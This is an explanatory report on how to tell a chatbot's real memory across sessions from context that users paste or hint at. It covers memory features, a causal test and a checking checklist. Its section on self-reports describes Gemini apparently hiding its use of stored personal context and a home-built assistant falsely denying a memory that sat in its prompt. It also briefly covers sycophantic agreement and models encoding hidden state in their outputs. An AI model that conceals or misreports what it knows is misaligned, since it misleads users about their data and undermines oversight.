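# Telling a model's real memory across sessions from context the user brings back

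## What can carry information from one chat to another?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are products that let people use a model through an interface. A session is one conversation, which begins when a user opens a new chat or a programmer starts a new series of requests to the model's API (the interface through which other software calls it). People often report that a chatbot remembered them in a session where it should have known nothing about them. Some of these reports describe real memory, but in others the user brought the information back, often without noticing, or the model guessed well.

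On Monday, a user plans a garden watering system with a chatbot and names the project Heron. On Thursday, she opens a new chat, and the reply mentions Heron. The product may have saved a note on Monday and added it to Thursday's chat. She may have pasted in Monday's shopping list, which had "Heron v2" at the top. Or she may have asked whether they were still on "the bird project", and the model guessed a bird that stands in water. The reply reads the same in every case, so the only way to tell which happened is to check the model's input.

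### What a model receives for each reply

A model's context is all the text and files it receives for one reply. It includes the user's new message, the conversation so far, and text that the product adds but does not normally show, such as the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of tools, and sometimes notes about the user. A writer at noperator.dev saw some of this hidden text when unfamiliar prompts appeared on the screen during a Claude "deep research" task. The writer feared that the prompts came from other users and reported them to Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic answered that the display had exposed internal context, including the system prompt, the writer's own profile preferences and some example queries that Anthropic had written.

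The model uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to turn this context into a reply. Ordinary use does not change them. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, Willison (2024) compares a model to a stateless function call, which takes in text, returns a continuation and is the same afterwards. He quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes once loaded. The file therefore cannot store a record of Monday's chat. The model also computes intermediate values while producing a reply, but according to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), systems typically discard these when the computation ends. Such a model is stateless, meaning that each reply depends only on the weights, the context and random sampling.

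Even within one chat, continuity comes from resending the earlier messages. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, says to send the full conversation with every request. In its examples, the message "Hello, Claude" counts as 12 input tokens (word fragments), while a follow-up question sent with that greeting and its answer counts as 30. Programmers can also write Claude's side of the conversation themselves and send it as history, and a stateless model has no record of its own to check it against. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each text request to its models as "independent and stateless".

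The product around the model does not have this limit. Anthropic is testing "message threads", in which the server keeps the conversation and the programmer sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems in general terms. It separates the persistent state, which is everything that survives a session, from the part the system loads at a given step. The system may load that part by default, or only when a search or a tool call fetches it. The context then consists of the system's instructions, the history of the current session, the loaded part and the new input. A stored note about Heron has no effect on the reply unless it enters the context.

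### The possible routes

The name could have reached Thursday's reply by any of the routes in the table. The last column shows whether each route counts as persistence, which means that information from an earlier session reaches a later one without the user supplying it again.

| Carrier | Route | Example | Persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Memory feature | The product saved "working on Heron" on Monday and adds the note to new chats. | Yes |
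| Product | Search over past chats | The product searches old chats for "watering system" and finds Monday's. | Yes |
| Product | Files | Monday's plan sits in a project folder that the product loads into new chats. | Yes, if Monday's session produced the file |
| Product | Connected apps and web search | The chatbot reads a calendar entry, "Heron: buy pump". | Only if Monday's session wrote the entry |
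| Product | Training on chats | The provider trains a later model on Monday's chat, and that model produces the name. | Yes, but hardly by Thursday |
| Product | Cache | The server reuses stored computation for an opening text that both sessions share. | No, if it works as intended: the later prompt already holds that text |
| Product | Fault that mixes accounts | A bug puts a stranger's chat about another Heron into hers. | Yes, from someone else's session |
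| User | Pasted text | She pastes Monday's parts list, with the name in its heading. | No |
| User | Saved instructions | She wrote "I run project Heron" in her settings and forgot about it. | No |
| User | Leading question | She asks, "Are we still on the bird project?" | No |
| User | Writing style | She writes just like her public blog about Heron, which was in the training data. | No |
| User, unknowingly | Hidden note | Monday's reply held a coded mark, and she pastes that reply back. | No, since she carries the text |
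| Nobody | Lucky or default guess | The model suggests "Heron" to many people with garden projects. | No |

Willison warned in 2024 that many providers' terms let them use chats to improve their models, and that providers say little about how they do it. A model with fixed weights can't learn during a conversation, but a later version could be trained on that conversation.

The hidden note is a borderline case. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, use the term "implicit memory" for a model's ability to carry state between separate interactions by encoding it in its own output. This works only if the output comes back to a model as input (reingestion), as when someone asks a coding assistant to write a program and later opens a new session to have it revised. Salem and colleagues produced the behaviour by prompting and by extra training, and do not claim that today's models do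 it unprompted. Under this report's definition, such a note is user-carried context because the user puts the text into the new session, even if she doesn't know what is hidden in it.

A model can also appear to remember when nothing has carried over from an earlier chat. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied chats from a free public chatbot that ran in 2023 and 2024. It had no accounts, and its published code passed the model only a model name, the current conversation and the sampling settings, so memory across sessions was impossible. From 11,429 conversations about Python programming, they picked out 754 candidates and read them by hand. In 450 of these, a user seemed to expect something the tool could not do, and in eight, the user expected it to know an earlier conversation. One user asked for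 a reminder of an earlier system message, and the model correctly replied that it kept nothing between interactions. Another said that a laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics. The model replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?", which the user could easily have taken as recognition. These eight cases are weak evidence of how common the belief is, particularly as O'Brien and colleagues left out users who mentioned an earlier chat and pasted in the relevant part. They took the pasting as a sign that these users did not expect the model to remember unaided.

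### The test question

The routes come apart once the user's contribution has its own symbol. Let T be everything the user supplies, which covers typed messages, pasted text, uploads and instructions saved in the settings ("typed text" for short). Let A be the text that the product adds, W the weights and R the reply. The model draws its reply from the distribution

p(R | T, A, W).

Now let S be the earlier session. Persistence means that R still depends on S when T is held fixed. In other words, there is some typed text t for which two different earlier sessions, s and s′, lead to different distributions of replies:

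p(R | T = t, S = s) ≠ p(R | T = t, S = s′).

In everyday use nobody holds T fixed. What a user sees is the overall relation between the earlier session and the reply, which, for fixed weights, is

p(R | S) = Σ p(T | S) · p(A | T, S) · p(R | T, A, W),

where the sum runs over all possible T and A. S appears twice on the right-hand side. In p(A | T, S) the product makes the link, and that is persistence. In p(T | S) the user makes it, because people who have just had a session about Heron type different things from people who have not. If the typed text itself depends on the earlier session, the reply can match that session perfectly with no persistence at all. (Training on chats would add a third link, through W.)

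Suppose a coin toss on Monday decides whether the project is called Heron or Otter. The figures, which are invented, give the chance that Thursday's reply contains the word "Heron".

| What the user types on Thursday | Product memory | After a Heron session | After an Otter session |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carry on with Heron" or "Carry on with Otter", whichever applies | Off | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "What is my project called?" in both cases | Off | 0.02 | 0.02 |
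| "What is my project called?" in both cases | On | 0.90 | 0.00 |

In the top row, the match is perfect even though there is no memory, because the user's question contains the name. With the question held fixed and memory off, the match disappears, though the model still happens to say Heron in 2% of replies. With memory on, the gap between the two sessions is 0.90, and the user cannot have caused it because the typed text was identical. The name in the top row is easy to spot, but a user who writes "the bird one" after a Heron session and "the furry one" after an Otter session produces a smaller gap in the same way, and may well not notice.

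In statistics, this comparison measures a controlled direct effect, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines as the change in Y when X changes and the variables in between stay at chosen values. In one example, a job discrimination case, the court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of another race and everything else had been equal. Here X is the earlier session, Y is whether the reply contains the name, and the typed text is held fixed. The text that the product adds also lies between the earlier session and the reply, but a tester has to let it vary because it is the route being tested.

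The choice of fixed text can also affect whether a test detects memory. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient is kept off aspirin, the drug appears useless. Similarly, a chatbot might search old chats only when a message refers to past work. If the tester types "hello" after each session, the replies will not differ, whereas "What did we decide on Monday?" might trigger the search. A negative result for one text may therefore not hold for another. The text must also be the same whichever session came before, which in practice requires a script or a person who does not know the answer.

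The same precaution is needed inside a single session. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) tested how long a model's internal state keeps a trace of its opening prompt. Xiang followed two different prompts with the same human-written passage and found that the difference in internal state shrank as the passage went on. If the model had instead written its own continuation of each prompt, the two texts would have differed, and a difference in internal state might have been only a response to the different text.

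### Two opposite mistakes about memory

Popular accounts of chatbot memory tend towards one of two extremes, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects both. The paper is a taxonomy of common errors, and the fourth entry concerns memory. At one extreme people believe that the chatbot learns from their chats and remembers their secrets, like a diary that keeps growing. At the other they believe that it is stateless and remembers nothing, so that any continuity is a trick of the interface. Lin's answer is that a deployed system has three layers of memory:

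- Parametric memory is the information in the weights, a lossy compression of the training data.
- Contextual memory is whatever the current context holds, for as long as it fits within the model's limit.
- External memory is what the product stores outside the model, such as logs, profiles and documents, and puts back into the context selectively.

On this account, "stateless" means only that the model's weights don't change during use. The first belief wrongly attributes the effects of external memory to the weights, and the second leaves out external memory.

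In the notation above, parametric memory is W, contextual memory is T and A together, and external memory is one of the stores the product draws A from. Lin does not need to separate T from A, because a model uses a pasted transcript and a saved note in the same way, but the separation is essential to the question of persistence.

Lin's argument is conceptual and gives no figures for how many people hold either belief, but there are real users who hold each one. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train it. Some participants interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought instead that memory lasted only within "the same dialogue window". Users who believe this may open a new chat to get a clean start, but they may not get one if a memory feature is switched on.

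That second belief is the riskier one for privacy. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which compares ChatGPT's memory profiles with about 180,000 conversations, cites earlier research in which most users assumed that sensitive disclosures stayed within one chat. It also cites audits suggesting that the great majority of memory entries build up in the background without the user noticing at the time. The entries can be intimate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of a note about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A user who dismisses a real memory as coincidence will leave such notes in place. If she instead mistakes text she pasted herself for surveillance, she may delete her saved memories and find that the "memory" comes back. Lin suggests it is more useful to ask where the product stores the information and under what policy it reuses it than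 to ask whether the model remembers.

Memory carried between chats can also undermine evaluations. A researcher who asks a chatbot the same question in twenty new chats usually treats the answers as independent draws, but they aren't independent if the product carries a note from the first chat into the rest. A mistake or hint in the first chat can then spread to all of them. Salem and colleagues also list benchmark contamination among the risks of reingested output. Lin advises testing the deployed configuration and reporting which memory layers were active.

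Some users conclude from a familiar personality in a new chat that a lasting individual is behind it. If they pasted in a description of that personality, the description explains the resemblance, and any capable model might produce much the same character from it. Even real persistence would not prove that a lasting individual exists. In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) argues that for an AI system to remain the same interlocutor over time, it needs stable goals, lasting self-correction, a steady voice and a consistent role as well as memory. He regards present memory features as storage whose contents the product replays into the prompt, which gives an appearance of remembering. His standard is stricter than persistence as defined here, which a replayed note meets. In his example, a user mentions a food allergy in one session and asks for help with meals four sessions later.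 The product may still have the allergy on file but fail to mention it.

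## How do memory features work, and how can a tester tell whether one is active?

A memory feature stores information from past chats and adds it to the context of new ones. It is the first thing to rule out when a chatbot seems to remember, because it may be on without the user having chosen it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts. Google also turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default when it introduced the feature.

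Memory features have two common designs. In one, software writes notes or summaries about the user and inserts them into later chats. In the other, the model searches the old chats when a message seems to call for it.

### Notes that the product inserts

Suppose Monday's chat about Heron takes place in a product that keeps notes. The name reaches Thursday's chat in four steps:

1. During Monday's chat, or some time afterwards, a model reads the conversation and writes a note such as "User is building a garden watering system called Heron."
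2. The product stores the note under the user's account, separately from the chat.
3. When she opens a new chat on Thursday, the product puts the note into the context along with her first message.
4. The model reads the note like any other text in its context and may use it in the reply.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models use stored memories, write the simplest form of this prompt as

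p = [M ∥ q],

where M is the full set of stored memories, q is the new question and ∥ stands for joining two pieces of text. M belongs to A, the text that the product adds.

Products differ in when they write the notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote them only during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reads many past chats and writes a description of the user without being asked. The June 2026 version builds on this process and also revises stored notes. For example, after July, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. A memory can therefore appear in words nobody typed, so a tester who searches the old chats for the exact phrase may find nothing.

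Claude saves its notes, which Anthropic calls topics, while the user chats, so a deadline that changes in one conversation is already up to date in the next. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the same store serves Cowork, a product that users hand whole tasks to. A fact the user gave only to Cowork can therefore turn up in a chat. A few organisations still use an older version of Claude's memory, which summarises chats every 24 hours. A tester there who opens the second chat an hour after the first could wrongly conclude that memory was off.

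Outside users worked out much of how ChatGPT's 2025 memory feature worked. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) says he first guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats, but an investigation by Johann Rehberger persuaded him that it kept a detailed summary and inserted it into every new chat. Willison then prompted ChatGPT to print the summary, which covered his interests in databases, cooking and pelicans, and named the town where he lives. The model generated the printout, so it could have contained errors, but it matched his past conversations in far more detail than a guess could have.

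The same printout listed his type of phone, the local hour, the age of his account (237 weeks) and the name on it. None of this has to come from an earlier chat. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* confirms that ChatGPT may use the account name when its setting for past chats is on. A chatbot that greets a user by name in a new chat is therefore not necessarily remembering an earlier one.

### Searches through old chats

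In the search design, the product keeps the chats and the model fetches passages from them. In Claude it works like this:

1. The user refers to the past, for example by writing "Let's continue where we left off with Heron."
2. The model sends a search request (a tool call) with suitable words, such as "Heron watering system".
3. The product looks for matching passages in the user's old chats and adds them to the context.
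4. The model answers from those passages. The search appears in the chat as a tool call, and the reply carries citations that link to the old conversations.

Anthropic offers this search on paid plans. In an ordinary chat, it covers other chats outside projects (folders that group chats and files), and within a project it covers only that project's chats. Search and memory have separate switches, so a user who turns memory off may still have search on.

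A search leaves a visible trace, so this design is easier to detect once it has run one. But a search triggered by a message about the past may still miss the right passage. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passed a memory to the model only if its similarity in meaning to the question exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 60%, irrelevant memories stopped affecting the answers, but most of the relevant ones disappeared too. The share of questions on which models failed to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. In a product with a strict filter, an answer that shows no memory is therefore weak evidence that the store is empty.

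### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

All three products now combine stored notes with some way of consulting past chats. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches the user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer. Google says Gemini similarly checks whether custom instructions, past chats or connected Google apps could help.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
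| What a new chat can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files, connected apps | Saved topics, profile preferences, project memory, searches of past chats | Past chats, saved information, custom instructions, connected Google apps |
| Visible sign of use | A "Sources" list under the reply | A tool call and citations when the model searches | A "Your saved info" label under the reply |
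| After the user deletes a chat | Saved memories made from it can remain | Memory entries made from it remain | The chat stops having an effect after a short delay |
| How to open a chat without memory | Temporary chat, set to Unpersonalized | Incognito chat, or memory switched off before the first message | Temporary chat |

The presence of a sign in the second row is more useful than its absence. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May, when ChatGPT's source list launched, that the list shows some of the context behind an answer, and OpenAI's help page still warns that the list may leave factors out. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini's label usually appears when Gemini has used saved information, but Gemini sometimes displays it incorrectly. Claude shows no icon in an ordinary chat with memory on. If the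 user switches memory off for one chat, a crossed-out icon appears beside the title, and a tester can screenshot it as a record.

Two people who follow the same instructions may also be testing different products. MemoryPlugin's *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)* reports that Gemini's memory needs two settings, Memory and Keep Activity, to be on, and is unavailable on work and school accounts and in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. This is a post on a software vendor's blog, so it is weaker evidence than Google's own pages. In Claude business accounts, memory starts on for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026 and off in older ones. A report that "Claude remembered me" or "Gemini didn't" therefore means little without the account type, the country and the date.

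### What "memory off" can leave behind

The most common check is to delete the old chat, open a new one and ask about it. If the chatbot's answer still includes details about Heron, they may come from a saved note. Both OpenAI and Anthropic store notes separately from the chats they came from, so deleting Monday's conversation can leave the note in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They must also remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, library files and connected apps. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again doesn't delete it from any of these places.

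Next, the tester might open the settings and read what the product has stored. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that can omit less relevant details and information from sources it does not display individually, so Heron may appear in a reply even if it is missing from the summary. Claude's settings page is more useful because, according to Anthropic, it lists everything Claude remembers, organized by topic. The list does not include the old chats that Claude can search.

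Turning off a setting may also not take effect immediately. When a user turns off ChatGPT's use of chat history, OpenAI schedules the information it has drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a change to a project's memory setting may take a few hours. Google saves Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even when the user has turned Keep Activity off, to run the service and process feedback. The model may not be able to read a saved copy in a new chat, but a tester who changes a setting and runs the test a minute later does not know whether the change had taken effect.

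Turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves past chats in the account, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again. When a user pauses Claude's memory and later resumes it, Claude does not add the conversations held during the pause. Users can also start a single Claude chat with memory off. That chat neither uses nor adds to memory, but it stays in the history, where a later chat can still find it by searching. If a tester mentions Heron in such a chat and asks about it in an ordinary one the next day, Claude may be able to answer.

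Features that aren't called "memory" can also give a model information about the user. Custom instructions can contain a line the user has forgotten writing, such as "I run project Heron". According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude can read a user's personal preferences and custom styles even in an incognito chat, although it cannot use its memory there. Google (2026) lists Search and YouTube history among the information that Gemini can take from other Google services, along with the page open in the Chrome browser. Gemini might therefore mention "Heron" to a user who searched the web for "Heron pump" but never typed the name in Gemini. Google asks users to opt in before Gemini draws on their connected apps, but people can forget that they agreed.

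For safety, OpenAI also lets ChatGPT use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned memory and personalisation off. This could affect a test whose messages describe a crisis, but it is unlikely to bring up a garden project.

Since 27 August 2026, ChatGPT's temporary chat has come in two forms. A Personalized temporary chat can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, while an Unpersonalized one uses none of them. The user has to choose before sending the first message and cannot change the setting later. OpenAI's release notes for that day gave Unpersonalized as the default, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports the same default for a free account in Germany, checked two days later. But OpenAI's current help page, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, names no default and says users can turn personalisation off before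 they begin, which could suggest that it starts on.

OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* adds to the confusion by stating that temporary chats still follow custom instructions. It also describes the Mac app as available to a small portion of users, so the page is probably out of date. The safest course is to select Unpersonalized by hand each time and keep a screenshot. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat that memory can draw on.

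Some testers use the API to avoid consumer memory features. A plain API request doesn't include consumer memory, but a developer can add a memory feature. Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude create, read and change files in a directory and consult them in future conversations. When a developer enables it, Claude checks the directory before starting a task. An app built on an API may do this without telling its users, so testers can be sure that no memory was active only if they can see the requests.

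### Stored facts that surface unasked

The effects of a memory feature are more puzzling when the user hasn't asked about earlier work. Soon after ChatGPT's upgrade in April 2025, Willison uploaded a photo of his dog, Cleo, sitting on gravel and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume and, in the background, a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives. He had not mentioned the town in his request. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the photo's setting and that he had previously mentioned being in Half Moon Bay. The summary he later got ChatGPT to print also named the town and linked it to his conversations about pelicans.

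Memory is the best explanation here, though one picture is not enough to rule out others. The photo might have contained a clue to the location, or the model might have chosen a town on the Pacific coast because the request was for a pelican. Repeating the request with memory off would have distinguished between these explanations. Willison had to restart another experiment because of memory. He had given ChatGPT a photo of his neighbourhood to test whether it could work out the location from the image, then realised that it could tell where he lived from his previous chats.

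Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often stored facts intrude in this way. They gave 18 models a system prompt containing between 4 and 16 facts about an invented user, then asked a question to which facts from other parts of the user's life were irrelevant. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and a grade of 3 or more counted as a leak. They asked each of 200 such questions three times, and a model failed a question if at least one of its three replies leaked. The median model failed on 53% of the questions. Facts about education appeared especially often in answers about health, with a failure rate of 61% across the models.

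The 53% is not an everyday rate. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of facts and questions that would provoke leaks, and the rule of one leak in three raises the figure further. If each reply to each question leaks independently with the same probability p, a failure rate of 53% means that

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.53,

which gives p ≈ 0.22. If instead some questions always cause a leak and the rest never do, p is 0.53. The share of single replies with a leak therefore lies somewhere between 22% and 53% for a model at the median. In a control, they shuffled the stored facts among the questions at random, and failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. The leaks thus depended largely on which facts were in the prompt, and much less on there being a list of facts at all.

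A second set of 100 questions tested whether the models could use relevant memories. A model failed a question if it used only some or none of the relevant facts.

| Model | Irrelevant fact leaked into an answer | Relevant fact missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |
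| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 12% |

The table shows that two models given the same notes can use them very differently, though these models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may not behave the same way. Grok 4 would often reveal a stored fact in an unrelated answer, but GPT-5.2 seldom would, so a tester who chatted about other things and waited for a stored fact to come up could easily miss an active memory.

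Asking directly can also fail, as the right-hand column shows. GPT-4o fell short on 53 of the 100 questions even though the relevant facts were in its prompt every time. In OpenAI's own tests of the whole product, ChatGPT scored 67.9% for factual recall in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. At the 2026 rate, a single question about something from an old chat would still fail about one time in six with memory working normally.

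### Asking the model what it remembers

After a surprising reply, a tester can ask the chatbot how it knew, but the answer may be false. It is a self-report, which is what a model says about its own memory or about how it knew something. Gemini tries to name the connected sources it has used, and Google recommends asking for more information if it does not. Willison got a correct self-report when ChatGPT told him that he had mentioned Half Moon Bay. Other users have received false ones, in which the chatbot denied having a memory it had or claimed one it did not have.

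In late 2025, a developer who posts as JakaJancar published *I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up*. The developer had asked Gemini a basic programming question. Feedbagel's *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data* recounts that an otherwise ordinary reply ended by mentioning the developer's past use of Alembic, a tool for managing database changes. Gemini then denied having access to personal information. The developer opened the "Show thinking" view, which displays text the model produces before its answer. According to that text, Gemini could not "divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence". The developer later learned of a Gemini feature called Personal Context, which supplies such information.

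The post led to a long argument on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, which the site frontpage reproduces. JakaJancar accused Gemini, not Google, of a cover-up in that conversation. Several people thought it more likely that the model was following a clumsy instruction. Google may have told it never to mention the stored text, labeled user_context, unless the user brought it up, and the developer had not used that term when asking about the reply. One commenter reported getting Gemini to print the stored text, which ran to nearly 3,000 words of facts and instructions, including an order not to quote the raw chat history or use it as justification. The commenter could not rule out that Gemini had made some of it up.

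Another commenter in the thread, roywiggins, argued that the "thinking" text is not an infallible guide to what the model is doing, so the most one could say was that the text described a cover-up. A second commenter had asked a chatbot why a rabbit on his lawn liked to stay in the same spot, and the displayed reasoning referred to the rabbit's interest in "my lawn", as if the model had a lawn. A reasoning trace is output from the same model, so it can contain inventions just as the final answer can. In the Alembic case, the better evidence is that Gemini mentioned a true fact about the developer's past that was not in the question. Alembic is popular enough that a lucky guess is possible, and only a record of the model's input could rule it out.

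Such a record exists for a smaller case, a home-built assistant with an external memory, because its developer stores the complete context of every call to the model. On 16 August 2026 the developer told the assistant about finishing a course in AI safety. Six days later the developer mentioned the course again and added "I don't know if you knew that." The assistant replied that it had not known and had no memory of conversations before the session. But the logged prompt contained the sentence from 16 August, in a block of retrieved memories labelled as turns from earlier conversations. The sentence was also in the prompts for two calls shortly before. Twenty hours later, during a scheduled run, the assistant brought up its retrieved memories without the user asking.

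The developer then searched for similar denials in 88 calls that contained memories. The search found two candidates, but one was a false alarm, leaving 1 denial in 88 calls. This is a minimum, because the search may have missed denials that were worded differently. It is also a rate per call, not per question about memory, so if the subject came up in only ten calls, the assistant got it wrong in one of ten. The log shows that the reply was false but not why. The model may have overlooked a memory block at the end of a long context, treated inserted text as something other than its own memory, or given a stock reply prompted by the user's last remark. The developer also considered deliberate concealment but thought it the least supported explanation.

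The same log also contains the opposite error. Earlier that day, a faulty logging program had falsely recorded that the assistant refused a request. The assistant accepted the record as its own memory and added details. The memory feature was working, but the entry was false, and the assistant's account of it looked sincere. In another reported case, Gemini told a user that it had saved health data when it had not. The free chatbot that O'Brien and colleagues studied had no memory at all, yet it offered to continue a conversation it could not have had any record of. Models also make up explanations of how they recognised the author of a text.

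A self-report is useful as evidence only if the model gives different answers depending on whether the information is there. The relevant quantity is the ratio

p(model reports a memory | the fact came from storage) / p(model reports a memory | it did not).

If a model agrees that it remembers whenever a user sounds hopeful, it is about as likely to agree without a memory as with one, so its agreement is almost no evidence of memory. A tester can estimate both probabilities by asking the same question in chats whose full context is known. Asking for a specific detail usually works better. "Do you remember me?" invites a polite yes or a standard no, whereas "What did I name the project on Monday?" has an answer that the tester can check. If the model correctly answers "Heron" and nothing in the user's text hinted at it, the name is evidence of memory whether or not the model says it has one.

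### A checklist for finding out what the model received

The steps below are ordered from the most direct evidence to the least. Someone with access to the requests can often stop after the first step, but a user of an ordinary chatbot has to start at the third.

1. Save the full API request. It should include the system prompt, every message, all files, the tool definitions and any results that tools returned. Search it for the item that the model seemed to remember. If the item is there, trace where it came from. Check also whether the request refers to a conversation kept on the server or enables a memory tool, since the text sent would then be only part of the context. A count of cached tokens in the log does not by itself point to memory (it normally means that the server has reused computation for text already in the request).

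2. If someone else's app makes the requests, ask the developer for the same log. The browser's own network record is a poor substitute. It shows what the browser sent to the company, and the company may have added notes on its servers afterwards.

3. In a consumer product, copy every visible sign of retrieval before closing the chat: tool calls, citations, source lists and labels. Open the cited chat or file and check that it contains the item. If there are no signs, carry on with the next step.

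4. Search everything the account holds. For ChatGPT this means the memory summary, saved memories, custom instructions, past and archived chats, library files, projects and connected apps. For Claude it means the topics, profile preferences, project memory and past chats. Anthropic includes all memory entries in its data export, which a tester can search as text. In Gemini, check the saved information, past chats and connected Google services. Note the settings, the type of account and the date.

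5. Send exactly the same message again in a chat without memory, after clearing any custom instructions or preferences. Use an Unpersonalized temporary chat in ChatGPT, an incognito chat in Claude or a temporary chat in Gemini. According to Android Authority, Gemini's temporary chats stay out of the user's history and do not feed later personalisation, so repeated attempts there should not contaminate one another. Run the message several times in both conditions, since a model with memory on can miss a stored fact and a model without it can guess.

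6. Repeat the message from a new account that has no history, files or connected apps. If the item appears there too, the old account's memory is not needed to explain it, and the tester should look for the source in the message itself or in what the model would say to anyone.

7. Ask the model last, and in a separate copy of the chat if the product allows it, because the question adds new text to the context. Ask for a specific detail and where it came from, then look for it in the places listed in step 4. Keep the answer and any displayed reasoning as leads to check.

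## How do users bring old context back without noticing?

If the product's notes, searches and settings contain no trace of Heron, the next thing to check is T, the text the user supplied. She may have pasted in the old information, asked a question that contained it, kept it in a saved character description, or written in a tone that led the model back to the same voice. In the invented exchanges below, the words that carried the information are in bold.

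### Pasted transcripts and code

On Thursday the user opens a new chat, pastes sixty lines of the program that runs her pump and asks why the timer fails. The second line is a comment, "heron controller, waters tomatoes". The model replies that Heron's timer resets at midnight and suggests a fix. She hasn't typed the name all day and didn't notice it in the code, so she concludes that the model remembers Monday. Old information is easy to miss in code because names also appear in variables, file paths and error messages, and few people reread sixty lines before pasting them.

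A pasted chat brings back even more, because a stateless model continues an old conversation the same way it continues a new one. *Mockingbird* (2025), a paper on using language models for machine-learning tasks, explains that a developer can start a second branch from an existing chat history, which includes everything up to that point. Someone who pastes Monday's chat into Thursday's does the same by hand. If Monday's chat was about Heron, the model will most likely continue talking about Heron, with the same plans and jokes.

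Some people paste old material because they know the model needs it, while others paste it and still expect the model to remember the rest. To separate the two in their study of programmers' chats, O'Brien and colleagues counted a conversation as a mistaken belief in memory only if the user clearly referred to an earlier session, with words such as "last time" or "yesterday", and did not supply the material that the request depended on. They did not count "Remember what you wrote yesterday" followed by a block of code. They also excluded references to missing material without any such words, since the user might have forgotten to paste it. Eight conversations met the rule, or about 7 in every 10,000.

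In one of the eight, the user mentioned code that "you and i were working on earlier" and pasted a script. When the model described the script in general terms, the user objected that they had been working in Google Colab, an online programming tool, on someone else's code, and that the model had been supplying corrections. The complaint put all of this into the new chat. If the model had mentioned Colab a few messages later, the user could easily have thought it remembered the earlier session.

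The count of eight is a minimum. Two language models screened the conversations before any person read them, and the second rejected about half of what the first selected. The study also excluded beliefs expressed only in copied persona templates. Because most people who paste in their own context fall outside the count, the study can't show how often users supply the memory themselves.

### Questions that contain their answer

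Suppose a user pastes nothing and asks, "Do you remember **our name** for this watering project?" The model replies that it does and suggests Rainmaker. "No, **it was an animal**," she writes, and the model offers Otter. "**A bird!**" she writes, and the model replies, "Heron, of course." A week later, she may remember only that the model answered "Heron," and not the hints she gave it.

Each of her reactions narrowed the choice. Even n yes-or-no answers could have distinguished up to 2ⁿ names, so ten are enough to single out one name from 1,024. Her hints gave more information than a yes or no because each one named a category. Wrong guesses do the model little harm in such a conversation, since a friendly user treats them as steps towards remembering.

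Her first question also contains a presupposition. "Our name" takes for granted that the project has a name and that the model once knew it. The model could reply that it has no record of an earlier chat, but two parts of its training favour answering as if it remembers. In most of the text a model learns from, a person asked "do you remember" does share a past with the speaker, so a reply that draws on shared memory fits the pattern. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its replies, and if raters prefer warm agreement to a flat denial, this training makes agreement more likely. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made replies more convincing without making them more correct. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy.

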